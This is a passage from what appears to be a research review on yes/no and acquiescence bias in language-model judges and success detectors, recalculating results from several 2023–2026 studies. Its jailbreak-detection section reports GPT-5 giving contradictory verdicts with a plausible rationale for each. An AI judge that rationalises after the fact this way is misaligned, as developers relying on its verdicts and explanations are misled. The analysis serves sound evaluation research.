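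The word part still combines the printed word "yes" with the act of affirming. Huang separates them by replacing the words with letters, so that "A" means yes and "B" means no, or the other way round. Each dilemma has eight prompts, one for every combination of approve or oppose, letter meaning and printed order. A model that always picks A affirms in four of them and denies in the other four, so its preference averages out, as does a preference for the first option. A model that affirms whatever it is asked does so in all eight, a tendency Huang calls verdict attachment.

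Huang's "verdict attachment" is a form of acquiescence, though the name could easily mislead people who work with success detectors. Affirming "the agent failed" counts towards it just as much as affirming "the agent succeeded", so it doesn't measure leniency. It is the only one of Huang's components that fits survey researchers' definition of acquiescence. Leniency would show up in what Huang calls stance, the part of the answer that stays the same when the question is reversed. Huang's moral dilemmas have no answer key, so Huang can measure a model's stance but can't say whether it is too generous. With agents, a researcher could check this by comparing the stance with human labels.

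### What 1.35 million trials showed

Huang sent 1,353,104 prompts to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. The main analysis uses 18 of the 20 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet. The large number of trials makes each average stable, but the conclusions are still based on only 18 dilemmas.

The selected configurations have quite different profiles. Positive numbers mean a pull towards "yes", towards the option printed first, or towards affirming, and the maximum is 1.

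| Model and reasoning setting | Contrast with "yes" first | Position part | Word part | Affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, none | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.01 | +0.18 | +0.32 |
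| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.06 | −0.02 |

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 have the strongest apparent bias, and nearly all of it comes from the answer word and its position. When they answered with letters instead, neither model showed a clear tendency to affirm or deny. Sonnet 4.5's figures deserve some caution, because only 43% of its sets of yes-or-no prompts produced a full set of readable answers.

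Conversely, GPT-5.6 Luna would pass an ordinary reversed-question test, with a contrast close to zero, but it affirmed about 71% of the time when answering with letters. The result held for other labels, including numerals, plus and minus signs, and Chinese words for yes and no.

A general readiness to affirm should also produce extra "yes" answers, but Luna said "yes" only about 48% of the time when it could answer in words. Huang thinks the tendency was still present and the yes-no format hid it, which would require an opposing pull towards the word "no". Alternatively, the letter format may have produced some of the tendency, because the model has to translate its answer into a code. Claude Sonnet 5's results give some support to this second explanation. Its pull towards affirming was +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. If the tendency came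 only from the model, changing the symbols shouldn't have removed it.

Every configuration had at least one component that differed significantly from zero. This was still true of 20 of the 23 configurations after correcting for the number of comparisons and ignoring effects below 0.05. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort.

More reasoning reduced the large surface effects. Sonnet 4.5's contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22 when it could reason first. Luna's contrast barely changed between the lowest and highest reasoning settings (−0.08 and −0.09), but its pull towards affirming fell from +0.42 to +0.22, an improvement that the contrast alone would not have shown.

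Sonnet 4.5 often answered "no" to both questions, which could in principle mean that it held middle positions, neither approving nor opposing. Huang acknowledges that forced answers can't fully rule this out. But a model that really held a middle position would deny both propositions when answering with letters too, which would make its pull towards affirming strongly negative. Sonnet 4.5's pull was +0.04 with letters. Models also committed to one course in 97.5% of free-text replies.

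### Why the test cases and the reversal matter

Huang measured each model's view of each dilemma separately, by asking for numerical ratings in 24 different forms. The combined rating, $\theta$, runs from −1 to +1, and a threshold model much like the one above links it to the forced answers:

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right).$$

Here $p_+$ is the probability that the model endorses the course when a given pull favours it, $p_-$ is the probability when the pull opposes it, and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. The shift $m$ measures how far the wording moves the threshold. The width $s$ (unrelated to the judgment $s$ above) measures how abruptly the model switches from one answer to the other. When $\theta$ is far from zero, $p_+$ and $p_-$ are both near 0 or both near 1 and the wording makes no visible difference, so the contradictions come from the dilemmas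 on which the model is nearly undecided.

A small average bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many close calls the test contained. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 dilemmas near its tipping point and still showed almost no shift ($m = -0.03$, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.09). Gemini 3 Flash also had small averages, but only three dilemmas were near its tipping point, and in the fitted model its small contrast comes from two large shifts in opposite directions. Similarly, a success detector's strong lean towards "yes" could go unnoticed if it were tested only on obvious cases, where every agent either bought the right jacket or never found the shop. The test needs close calls, such as the trajectory in which the agent chose size L several pages before the end.

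How a researcher reverses the question also matters. Replacing "approve" with "oppose" changes only one word. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations with fully reworded questions, so that "yes" endorsed one course of action in one version and the alternative in the other. The equivalent for agents would be to replace "did the agent fail?" with a question like "did the agent leave the jacket unbought?"

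Luna's pull towards affirming shrank from +0.42 to +0.13, and the interval around the new figure includes zero. Its word effect grew from −0.03 to −0.29. The word effect also grew in Haiku 4.5, from −0.40 to −0.58, and in Sonnet 4.5, from −0.70 to −0.85. Huang therefore limits the claim about Luna to the one-word reversal. These components, including Luna's original +0.42, are not fixed properties of a model and may not carry over to a differently worded success question.

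Balancing the answer labels leaves at least one other bias in place. Huang and colleagues had models choose between two lettered statements, such as that an act was wrong or that it was right. On plain questions, all eight models in all six languages leaned towards the statement containing the word used in the question, by 0.08 on average. A detector asked "did the agent fail?" might likewise favour "the agent failed" over "the agent succeeded" because the question mentions failing. Also asking "did the agent succeed?" and averaging the results cancels this bias, but reversing only the order of the options doesn't.

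### How much disagreement comes from chance?

The lenient judge shows how many contradictions chance alone can produce. Suppose it still accepts 95% of successes and 40% of failures, but makes each decision independently at random. Its acquiescence score stays at 0, yet its answers to the two questions contradict each other on 32.6% of trajectories. The wording has no effect on this judge, so asking it the success question twice would produce the same rate of contradiction.

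Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to remove randomness, doesn't guarantee consistent answers. *Pinned and Still Unstable (2026)* reports a test in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at temperature 0, compared the same pairs of responses to 50 prompts ten times. Its verdict flipped 6.4% of the time on average, and all the flips occurred on ten of the prompts.

Hwang and colleagues ran a check of this kind on GPT-5-mini, one of their steadiest judges. Three runs of identical prompts disagreed on 0.8% of items, while its inconsistency rate between the two wordings was 5.69%, so chance explains little of that result. The other 13 judges in the study have no such baseline. An inconsistency rate of 6% would mean little for a judge as changeable as the one in *Pinned and Still Unstable*.

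*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) has the judge evaluate every item four times, twice under each of two wordings. It then subtracts the baseline, which is the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts, from its agreement across wordings. The wordings are paraphrases that ask in the same direction, but the method also suits reversed questions if the researcher first converts the answers to verdicts. In an earlier version of the benchmark, one template reversed the meaning of the answers, and without this conversion it inflated the measured disagreement for every judge.

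Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that subtraction can make a judge look insensitive to wording if it often disagrees with itself, because changing the question can then add little further disagreement. If the yes-leaning judge's impression of each trajectory is the same every time, it contradicts itself on 35 trajectories out of 100 when the question changes and on none when the question is repeated, a difference of 35 points. If it decides afresh each time at the same rates, it contradicts itself on 41 when the question changes and on about 29 when the question is repeated (the average for the two questions), a difference of only 12 points. The lean towards "yes" is equally strong in both cases, with an acquiescence score of +17.5. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore don't interpret any result where a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time.

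When a judge is very consistent, even a handful of changed verdicts will be statistically significant. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased? (2026)* therefore counts a change as a bias only if it exceeds chance by a stated margin. The median 2026 language model judge showed a bias in six of the paper's twelve tests at a margin of 2 points, and in three at a margin of 10. A developer would have to choose the margin based on how much error the training can tolerate.

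The repeat runs should also be done at the same time as the main test. Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers from June and August 2026, under the same model name and settings. One measure of the effect of printed order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.273. If a developer asks the success question in June and the failure question in August, a change in the hosted model could look like an effect of wording. Mixing the two questions and their repeats within one session avoids this problem.

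## Do language models lean towards "yes" or towards "no", and why?

Some language models say "yes" too often, others say "no" too often, and a single model can do either depending on the subject and the prompt. Published findings also conflict because researchers use different baselines. They have compared a model's yes-or-no answers with its answers to a two-option question, with the correct answers, and with its answers to the reversed question. The same answers can lean towards "no" by one comparison and towards "yes" by another.

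Nearly all of this evidence comes from opinion surveys, legal texts, moral dilemmas and questions about pictures. The results are relevant to success detectors because developers build them from the same kinds of model, but no model in these studies judged whether an agent had completed its task.

### Opinion polls

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early test, turned two-option questions from an American opinion panel into yes-or-no questions. One original asks whether the United States is more united or more divided than before the coronavirus outbreak. The new version begins "Wouldn't you agree" and asserts that the country is more united. Each model answered each version 50 times. The paper counted any excess of "yes" answers over the original's "more united" answers as acquiescence.

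Nine models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation showed no consistent human-like pattern across 176 such pairs. All nine also changed their answers significantly after edits that don't affect people's answers, such as typos or swapped letters. Any shift after a question is reworded is therefore hard to interpret, because it might have nothing to do with agreement.

The wording "Wouldn't you agree…?" is also a problem because it is an ambiguous negative question. Braun (2025) raised this objection in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* and designed a larger experiment to avoid the ambiguity.

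### A reported lean towards "no"

Braun gave five models nine classification tasks on legal documents, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. Some need no legal knowledge, such as deciding whether a sentence defines a term. Braun worded the question about each item in five ways. In the neutral wording, the model chooses between two named options, for example "Valid" or "Void" when asked what kind of clause this is. The other four wordings are "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

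Here, A is the first option named and B is the second. In reply to "Is this clause valid?" or "Do you agree…?", "yes" means A and "no" means B, but in reply to "Do you disagree…?" the meanings swap.

When Braun replaced the neutral wording with a plain yes-or-no question in English, "no" answers were between 31% and 203% more common than B answers had been, depending on the model. This is the opposite of the acquiescence seen in people. "Do you agree…?" had a similar effect. In four of the five models, "no" was also a more common answer to "Do you disagree…?" than B was under the neutral wording. Braun concluded that the models favour the word "no", whether it signals agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

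### Does the lean towards "no" survive a different baseline?

Braun's appendix gives reason to doubt an assumption in his conclusion, that the two-option question accurately shows what the models would say without a yes-or-no format. Option A was correct for 1,679 of the 3,394 English items, or 49%, yet the models chose it between 52% and 88% of the time. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model answered "Cap" for all 1,246 clauses in a task about limits on liability, although half of them contained no cap. In a task about clauses on soliciting customers, all five models chose "Restricted" for all 84 clauses, and half of those answers were wrong.

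A model that answers A too often has many answers it could switch to B, and switching may simply make it more accurate. Braun's combined results for the seven English tasks show that the plain yes-or-no question raised accuracy by 12 to 22 percentage points in four models and lowered it by about 2 in Llama-3.3-70B. Two of the five models still said "yes" more often than was correct, and the other three said it less often than was correct.

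The neutral prompt always listed A first, so a preference for the first option could explain part of A's popularity. But the yes-or-no prompts also listed "yes" first, so this preference could cause the shift only if it were weaker for "yes" and "no" than for labels such as "Cap" and "Uncapped". Braun didn't reverse the order, so his data can't show whether it was. The neutral prompt also mentioned liability, which may have favored the label "Cap".

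The comparison for "Do you disagree…?" has a more basic fault, because it matches "no" with B when "no, I don't disagree" means A. Llama-3.1-8B chose B 479 times under the neutral wording and said "no" to the "disagree" question 1,390 times, which Braun counts as an increase of 190%. But if the model had kept its neutral judgments, it would have said "no" 2,915 times, once for each A, which is more than twice as often as it did. All five models said "no" less often than their neutral judgments implied, by between 31% and 85%.

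The "agree" and "disagree" questions therefore both moved answers from A to B, although choosing B meant answering "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. A general lean towards "no" would have moved answers towards A under the "disagree" question. Both shifts started from a neutral wording under which the models chose A too often.

Comparing the two opposite questions avoids that starting point, since a consistent model's "yes" answers average 50% over the pair. The percentages below are recalculated from Braun's English counts, as he doesn't report the averages.

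| Model | "Yes" to the plain question (correct share 49%) | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Average of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral-24B | 38% | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 71% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37% | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 42% | 57% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o is close to neutral. Llama-3.3-70B averages 65%, an acquiescence score of +15 points, so it must have said "yes" to both questions on at least 30% of the items, which middle positions can't explain. The averages range from 43% to 67% in German and from 53% to 81% in Polish.

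The recalculation depends on Braun's table labelling the answers to the "disagree" question correctly, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to the text, these answers were inverted before scoring, but the appendix appears to score them without inverting them. Scored that way, GPT-4o would be right on 28% of the English items under the "disagree" question, compared with 82% under the "agree" question. If the answers recorded as "yes" mean "yes, I disagree", its accuracy is a plausible 72%, so the labels in the table are probably right. If they were reversed, the averages would run from 23% to 61%.

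Even with the correct labels, these figures don't establish a general lean towards "yes". Llama-3.3-70B's average comes almost entirely from the "disagree" question, to which it answered "yes" 92% of the time, and Braun tried only one phrasing of each question. "Yes" also came first in every yes-or-no prompt, so the lean could be towards the first option, one of the possibilities that Huang's experiments distinguished. The recalculation does show that the same replies can support opposite conclusions about the direction of the bias.

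### Facts and moral dilemmas

Another approach is to use questions with known answers, half of them "yes". Bhatt and Ivanova did this in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* (2025), with 16 open-weight models from four families (Falcon, Qwen, MPT and OLMo). Instead of asking for a written reply, they took as the model's answer whichever of "yes" and "no" it gave the higher probability as the next word. They defined bias as the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions. It runs from −1 for a model that always answers "no" to +1 for one that always answers "yes".

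One set of 2,100 questions was about properties of things, such as whether an iguana basks in the sun or whether a trolley does. When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes". In the other set, each of the 2,056 questions came after a sentence of context. For example, after reading that Chao is making Yan's job easier, the model had to say whether Chao is helping Yan. On these questions, three of the four families leaned towards "no".

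A model that answers "yes" when asked whether a trolley basks in the sun may be biased towards the word "yes", or it may attribute properties to things too freely, much as a lenient success detector accepts too many attempts. The context questions, by contrast, come in opposites, such as "helping" and "hindering", so too many "yes" or "no" answers to them are better evidence of a bias towards the word itself.

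Adding a line of instruction and two worked examples, one answered "yes" and one "no", changed the direction of the lean again in some cases. MPT's slight lean towards "yes" on the property questions became a lean towards "no", and Falcon's lean changed direction on the context questions. Within each family, all four models leaned the same way for a given set of questions and type of prompt, so the variation isn't just random noise.

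The evidence of a lean towards "no" is clearer for moral questions. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked models to imitate or advise on people's decisions in realistic dilemmas. The models endorsed inaction more often than human participants did. A preference for inaction would by itself produce many "no" answers to questions about whether someone should act, even if the models had no preference for the word "no".

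In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found that rewording the question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while the human participants did not. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* adds that the pattern appeared with different prompting methods and types of dilemma. This is a bias towards the answer "no" as well as towards inaction. Huang's later work on moral dilemmas showed that the word itself, its position and the act of denying could each contribute.

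GPT-4o is the exception here and the most balanced model in the recalculation from Braun's data, but the tasks are too different to establish a stable trait. Hasan and colleagues found that the direction also depended on the model for logical questions, with some of their 29 models strongly favouring "yes" and others "no".

### Models that read images

Many success detectors use vision-language models to judge screenshots or video frames. The evidence for a lean towards "yes" is much stronger for these models, at least for older open ones. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, on benchmarks made of paired prompts. Each pair differs slightly in either the picture or the question, so that the correct answer is "yes" to one prompt and "no" to the other.

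In Winoground, the model checks a picture against captions that contain the same words in a different order. SugarCrepe uses captions with small changes, such as "two zebras" becoming "two striped-and-spotted zebras". NaturalBench keeps the caption and changes the picture slightly. HallusionBench includes charts and optical illusions, and MME includes questions about details such as the landmark, film or type of place in a picture. The table shows how often three related models answered "yes".

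| Benchmark | Correct share of "yes" | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench | 42% | 90% | 87% | 68% |
| NaturalBench | 50% | 86% | 77% | 61% |
| SugarCrepe | 50% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Winoground | 50% | 95% | 91% | 74% |
| MME | 50% | 42% | 56% | 48% |

On Winoground, the smaller LLaVA-1.5 got both answers right in only 7% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25%, because it would give different answers within a pair half the time, more often than the model does.

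This model's lean is not constant, since it said "yes" too seldom on MME. The difference may depend on how close the decision is. In another benchmark, POPE, models judge whether an object is in a picture, and half the correct answers are "yes". LLaVA-1.5 said "yes" about 50% of the time when the absent objects were random, such as an aeroplane in a dining room, but 58% of the time when they fit the scene, such as a couch. The effect of wording in Huang's moral dilemmas also appeared mainly when the decision was close.

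Newer training has reduced the lean towards "yes" by very different amounts. LLaVA-NeXT has better-selected training data and reads images at a higher resolution than the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, but its "yes" shares on the first four benchmarks are only 3 to 9 points lower. The larger LLaVA-1.5 lacks those improvements, yet its shares are 15 to 24 points lower than the 7-billion-parameter version's.

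A different kind of training pushed models past the midpoint between leaning "yes" and leaning "no". In *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) collected correct answers to questions about images and had GPT-4o edit each one into a wrong answer of similar length and style. If a picture showed four planes, the wrong answer might be six. They made 30,000 such pairs, with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" among the yes-or-no questions. They then trained models on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

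Before this training, models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families all favoured "yes" on NaturalBench. Afterwards they answered "no" more often than "yes", most noticeably in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute the change to better perception and reasoning. On a balanced benchmark, better perception should move the share of "yes" answers towards 50% but can't by itself push it below 50%, so the training probably also changed how readily the models say "yes".

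### Is "yes" just the commoner answer?

The simplest proposed cause is that a model repeats whichever answer was more common in its training data. Wadhawan and colleagues give this explanation for vision-language models. They say that most instructions in LLaVA's training data are affirmative, so they balanced the answers in their own dataset.

Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the balance of answers, the edited wrong answers and the training method all changed together. The reported "yes" and "no" counts also cover only the original and finished models. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions about the same pictures, changing only the proportion of "yes" answers.

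Bhatt and Ivanova tested this idea less directly, by using language models to study why people tend to say "yes". People might do so because of social pressure or because they hear "yes" more often. Language models learn from patterns in text and face no such pressure, so if frequency alone produces this tendency, they should lean towards "yes" too. Bhatt and Ivanova found leans in both directions and concluded that the human tendency is mainly social.

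That is decent evidence against a fixed preference for "yes" learned from text, but not against word frequency as an explanation in general. Bhatt and Ivanova didn't count how often the two words appear in the models' training data. The more common answer might also depend on the kind of question, which would allow one model to lean "yes" about iguanas and "no" about Chao and Yan. They measured each model's preference between the two words with no question present, but subtracting it usually over-corrected the bias. A preference that stayed the same across questions would have been easier to remove.

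Examples in the prompt can also bias a model towards one answer. Earlier work that Hasan and colleagues describe found that models favour the label that appears most often among the examples, the label that appears last, and words that were common in training. Giving one "yes" example and one "no" example addresses the first bias, but one label still has to come last. The order of the examples could have contributed to the changes of direction that Bhatt and Ivanova saw when they added examples, though they didn't test this.

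### Does training to please users make models say "yes"?

Developers often finish training a chat model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between replies shape the reward. If people prefer replies that agree with them, this training could teach a model to say "yes". This idea resembles the explanation that people acquiesce out of deference.

The available comparisons are evidence against the idea that RLHF makes models say "yes" to win approval. Tjuatja and colleagues compared the original Llama 2 models with chat versions trained with RLHF. The original models were more likely to change their answers when a question was reworded to invite agreement, although an approval-seeking model should have been especially responsive to wording such as "Wouldn't you agree…?" The chat models were not less sensitive to every kind of change. Typos and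 scrambled letters generally affected them more than the original models, and where both versions reacted, the effects were 81% larger on average in the chat models.

Bhatt and Ivanova tested models in pairs, one trained to follow instructions and one not. On average, the instruction-trained models had a smaller bias for both sets of questions and both types of prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, the reduction was 0.16 on their scale for property questions, equivalent to about 8 percentage points in the share of "yes" answers, but only 0.04 for context questions.

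Neither study tests the effect of training to please on its own. The chat versions of Llama 2 were trained both to follow instructions and to satisfy human raters, and instruction training needn't involve raters at all. The models are also several generations old. Training to please might matter more when a prompt reveals the answer a user hopes for, which a bare question such as "Does an iguana bask in the sun?" doesn't do. The existing comparisons don't support training to please as an explanation for answers to bare questions, and the "no" answers to moral dilemmas would need some other explanation in any case.

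### What did changing a model's attention do?

The cause that experiments have tested most directly involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on different parts of its input as it produces a word. Each part receives a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Chan and colleagues divide a vision-language model's input into "system" material (everything before the image, including a start marker and general instructions), the image, and the user's question. Earlier studies found that the system material often receives more than 70% of the attention, although it contains little information about the task.

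Many researchers had assumed that such models make mistakes because they pay too little attention to the image. Chan and colleagues proposed that the system material takes attention away from both the image and the question. To test this, they altered the last 8 of the 32 layers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. They set the system material's weight to zero and divided it between the other two parts in proportion to what each already had. If $\alpha_s$, $\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_t$ are the original weights of the system material, the image and the text of the question, the new weight of the image is

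$$\alpha_i' = \alpha_i + \alpha_s \cdot \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_t},$$

and the same rule applies to the text. If the original weights were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the image would end up with about 0.67 and the question with 0.33.

Moving attention from the system material to the image and question reduced the share of "yes" answers from 95% to 75% on Winoground, from 90% to 60% on HallusionBench and from 86% to 67% on NaturalBench, and accuracy improved on all three. Removing attention from the system material without moving it elsewhere had almost no effect, so the extra attention to the image and question appears to matter.

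On HallusionBench, moving attention from the system material to the question alone surprisingly lowered the share of "yes" answers more than moving it to the image alone. The share fell to 39% with the question, close to the correct 42%, but only to 66% with the image. Accuracy was also higher with the question, at 58% compared with 52%. Neglect of the image therefore can't fully explain the bias towards "yes".

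Chan and colleagues suggest that late attention to the system material leaves the model with a coarse summary of its input. The summary is enough to recognise a landmark, but when it isn't detailed enough to answer a finer question, the model defaults to "yes". As evidence, they found that the model's internal representations of the image and text became less alike after the intervention, which suggests less blending of the two.

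Some of their other results fit a simpler explanation, that the intervention mainly makes the word "yes" less likely. On MME, LLaVA-1.5 already said "yes" too rarely, and redistributing attention lowered the share of "yes" answers from 42% to 29% and reduced accuracy. On NaturalBench, accuracy rose by 5.8 points on yes-or-no questions but by only 0.4 points on questions with options A and B, which should also have improved if the model could now make out finer details. In one example, the model first said that a picture of a pizza topped with strawberries showed a normal scene. After the intervention it said "no", but it described the topping as unusual both times.

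The finding doesn't transfer well to every model. LLaVA-NeXT responded much as the smaller LLaVA-1.5 had, but the same redistribution increased the share of "yes" answers on three of five benchmarks in the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. The accuracy of Qwen2-VL, which comes from another family, changed by less than 0.5% on every benchmark. Chan and colleagues propose testing text-only models but haven't done so, so their experiment can't explain Braun's results or the "no" answers to moral dilemmas.

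Where the intervention works, it shows that attention in the late layers helps produce the "yes", but not why the model defaults to "yes" rather than "no". Chan and colleagues mention unbalanced training data as a tentative explanation from earlier work. Both causes could contribute, with the data teaching the model a default answer and weak attention to the question making the model use it, but only the effect of attention has been tested directly.

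## How stable are model judges when the question is reversed or the outcome is suggested?

In published tests, even the most consistent judges contradict themselves on nearly 6% of items when the question is reversed, and a false note about the outcome can overturn a much larger share of correct verdicts. Reversing the question changes what "yes" means, so it tests whether the judge favours "yes". Suggesting an answer keeps that meaning the same and tests how far the judge defers to what it has read. Telling the judge what will happen to the judged model if it scores badly doesn't suggest an answer, but it may change how strict the judge is. Only the experiments on suggested answers include judges of agents; the others use judges of text.

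### Fourteen judges, four reversed questions

Hwang and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, four from Meta's Llama 3 family and six from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. The smallest has about a billion parameters. Each model judged the same items under both versions of a question.

| Task | Items | Question | Reversed question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
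| Jailbreak detection | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance towards a prohibited goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

Every prompt included instructions to think step by step, give a one-sentence rationale and then answer "Yes" or "No". Only the last word of the response counted. The table gives the inconsistency rates and acquiescence scores (in percentage points) of six of the 14 judges.

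| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreak | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.1% | 6.7% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 5.69% | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 10.7% | 2.1% | 4.7% | 5.77% | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 7.89% | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.8% | 12.7% | 70.9% | 4.3% | 26.42% | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.7% | 63.0% | 44.9% | 45.4% | 59.51% | −18.22 |
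| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.4% | 80.1% | 34.2% | 91.6% | 66.29% | +0.19 |

GPT-5-mini has the lowest average, but it is still well above the model's 0.8% for repeats of the same prompt. Its lead over GPT-5 means little because the average gives the 300 jailbreak items the same weight as each set of 1,000. If every item counts equally, GPT-5 has the lower average, at about 4.7% against 5.5% for GPT-5-mini.

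Larger models are mostly more consistent, but not always. Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on only 4% of the grammar items but on 71% of the toxicity items. A judge that guessed at random would contradict itself half the time, so guessing alone can't explain the three highest figures for Llama 3.2 1B. For more than nine in ten grammar sentences, that model gave the same answer when asked if the sentence was correct and when asked if it was incorrect.

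With every item counted equally, the inconsistency rate and the score together imply that Qwen 2.5 3B said "no" to both questions on about 48% of items and "yes" to both on about 11%. Hwang and colleagues read through its answers and describe a tendency to default to "no". Llama 3.2 1B gave each kind of contradictory answer on about 32% of items, so the two cancelled out in its score.

All four OpenAI judges lean towards "no", by 0.6 to 1.4 points. All four Llama judges have positive scores, but the smallest judge's +0.19 amounts to about a dozen items out of 3,300 and could easily be chance. In the Qwen family, the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lean towards "no", and the two largest lean towards "yes".

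These leans are small for the better judges, but they account for most of the remaining contradictions. About four in five of GPT-5's contradictions are double "no" answers, and about four in five of Llama 3.3 70B's are double "yes" answers. Llama also leaned towards "yes" in the recalculation from Braun's legal texts, but its score there was +15 points. A model may lean in the same direction on different sets of questions, but by different amounts.

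How often judges answer "yes" also depends on the task. After subtracting each model's overall lean, Hwang and colleagues found that grammar and toxicity questions drew about 3 points more "yes" answers than average, and truthfulness and jailbreak questions about 3 points fewer. They attribute this to the meaning and risks of each task. But the prompts also gave the judge a different role for each task, such as "strict safety evaluator" for jailbreaks and "careful toxicity detector" for toxicity, which may explain part of the difference.

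### "Yes" twice, for opposite reasons

Asking for a rationale first did not prevent contradictions, and in some cases the rationales also contradict each other. One jailbreak item concerns a video game that glorifies war and violence against civilians. When asked whether the response provided concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered yes, because the response set out the game's format, missions and weapons. When asked whether the same response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also answered yes, because the description was generic and gave no methods or steps.

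The reverse happened with a plan to steal from a charity, where GPT-5 answered no to both versions of the question. It denied that the response gave concrete guidance, because the response was too vague, and also denied that the response avoided giving concrete guidance, because it described a specific tactic.

Hwang and colleagues call this post hoc rationalisation, meaning that the judge settles on an answer and then finds a reason for it. They may be right, but the examples also fit another explanation. Whether a response is specific enough to count as "concrete" is a matter of degree, and the judge might focus on whatever supports the claim in each question. That would explain a "yes" to both versions of the question, but not a "no" to both. Two hand-picked examples can't settle which explanation is right, but they show that a developer who read only one of GPT-5's rationales would find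 it reasonable.

### Are these questions exact opposites?

"Provide guidance" and "avoid guidance" are arguably contraries, like "succeeded" and "failed", so both can be false. Suppose a response contains a few useful hints, but not enough to achieve the prohibited goal. It doesn't provide guidance that would enable the goal, and it doesn't clearly avoid such guidance either, if "avoid" means steering clear of it. A judge could coherently answer "no" to both questions, but Hwang and colleagues would count those answers as a contradiction.

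This objection can't justify a double "yes", such as GPT-5's answers about the video game. It doesn't justify the answers about the charity either, because GPT-5 called the response too vague in one rationale and actionable in the other, rather than placing it in the middle.

The objection doesn't apply to the other three tasks, because "not truthful", "non-toxic" and "incorrect" each cover everything that the original word leaves out. But "Is the answer not truthful?" is the kind of ambiguous negative question that Hasan and colleagues warn about. The toxicity and grammar tasks have neither problem, so they give the cleanest evidence. The four OpenAI judges gave contradictory answers on an average of 3.6% of toxicity items and 6.1% of grammar items, compared with 9.8% of jailbreak items. The choice of words may therefore have inflated the jailbreak figure, but it doesn't explain the whole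 effect.

Reversing a question also rewords it, and rewording alone can change a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 judges pairs of instructions that asked for the same thing in the same direction, such as whether a statement is "factually correct" or "accurate". After they subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself, rewording still reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two it did so by more than their threshold for a meaningful effect. Hwang and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the gap of about 5 points between GPT-5-mini's 5.69% and its 0.8% combines the effects of reversing and rewording.

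They also report no accuracy figures, although their datasets have labels. When two answers conflict, we can't tell from the results which was right, whether the judge was lenient, or which version of the question a developer should prefer.

### Questions that name an answer

A question can suggest an answer without being reversed, as "This is a consumer question, right?" does. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on problems from law, medicine and finance. In one task, a person describes a dispute with a shop, and the model chooses which of four legal categories the dispute belongs to. The neutral version asks for the category. The other versions suggest a category, either the correct one or a wrong one.

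With the neutral question, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time. Accuracy rose when the question named the correct category and fell when it named a wrong one, but the size of the change varied widely between models.

| Model | Accuracy when the question names the correct answer | Accuracy when it names a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% |
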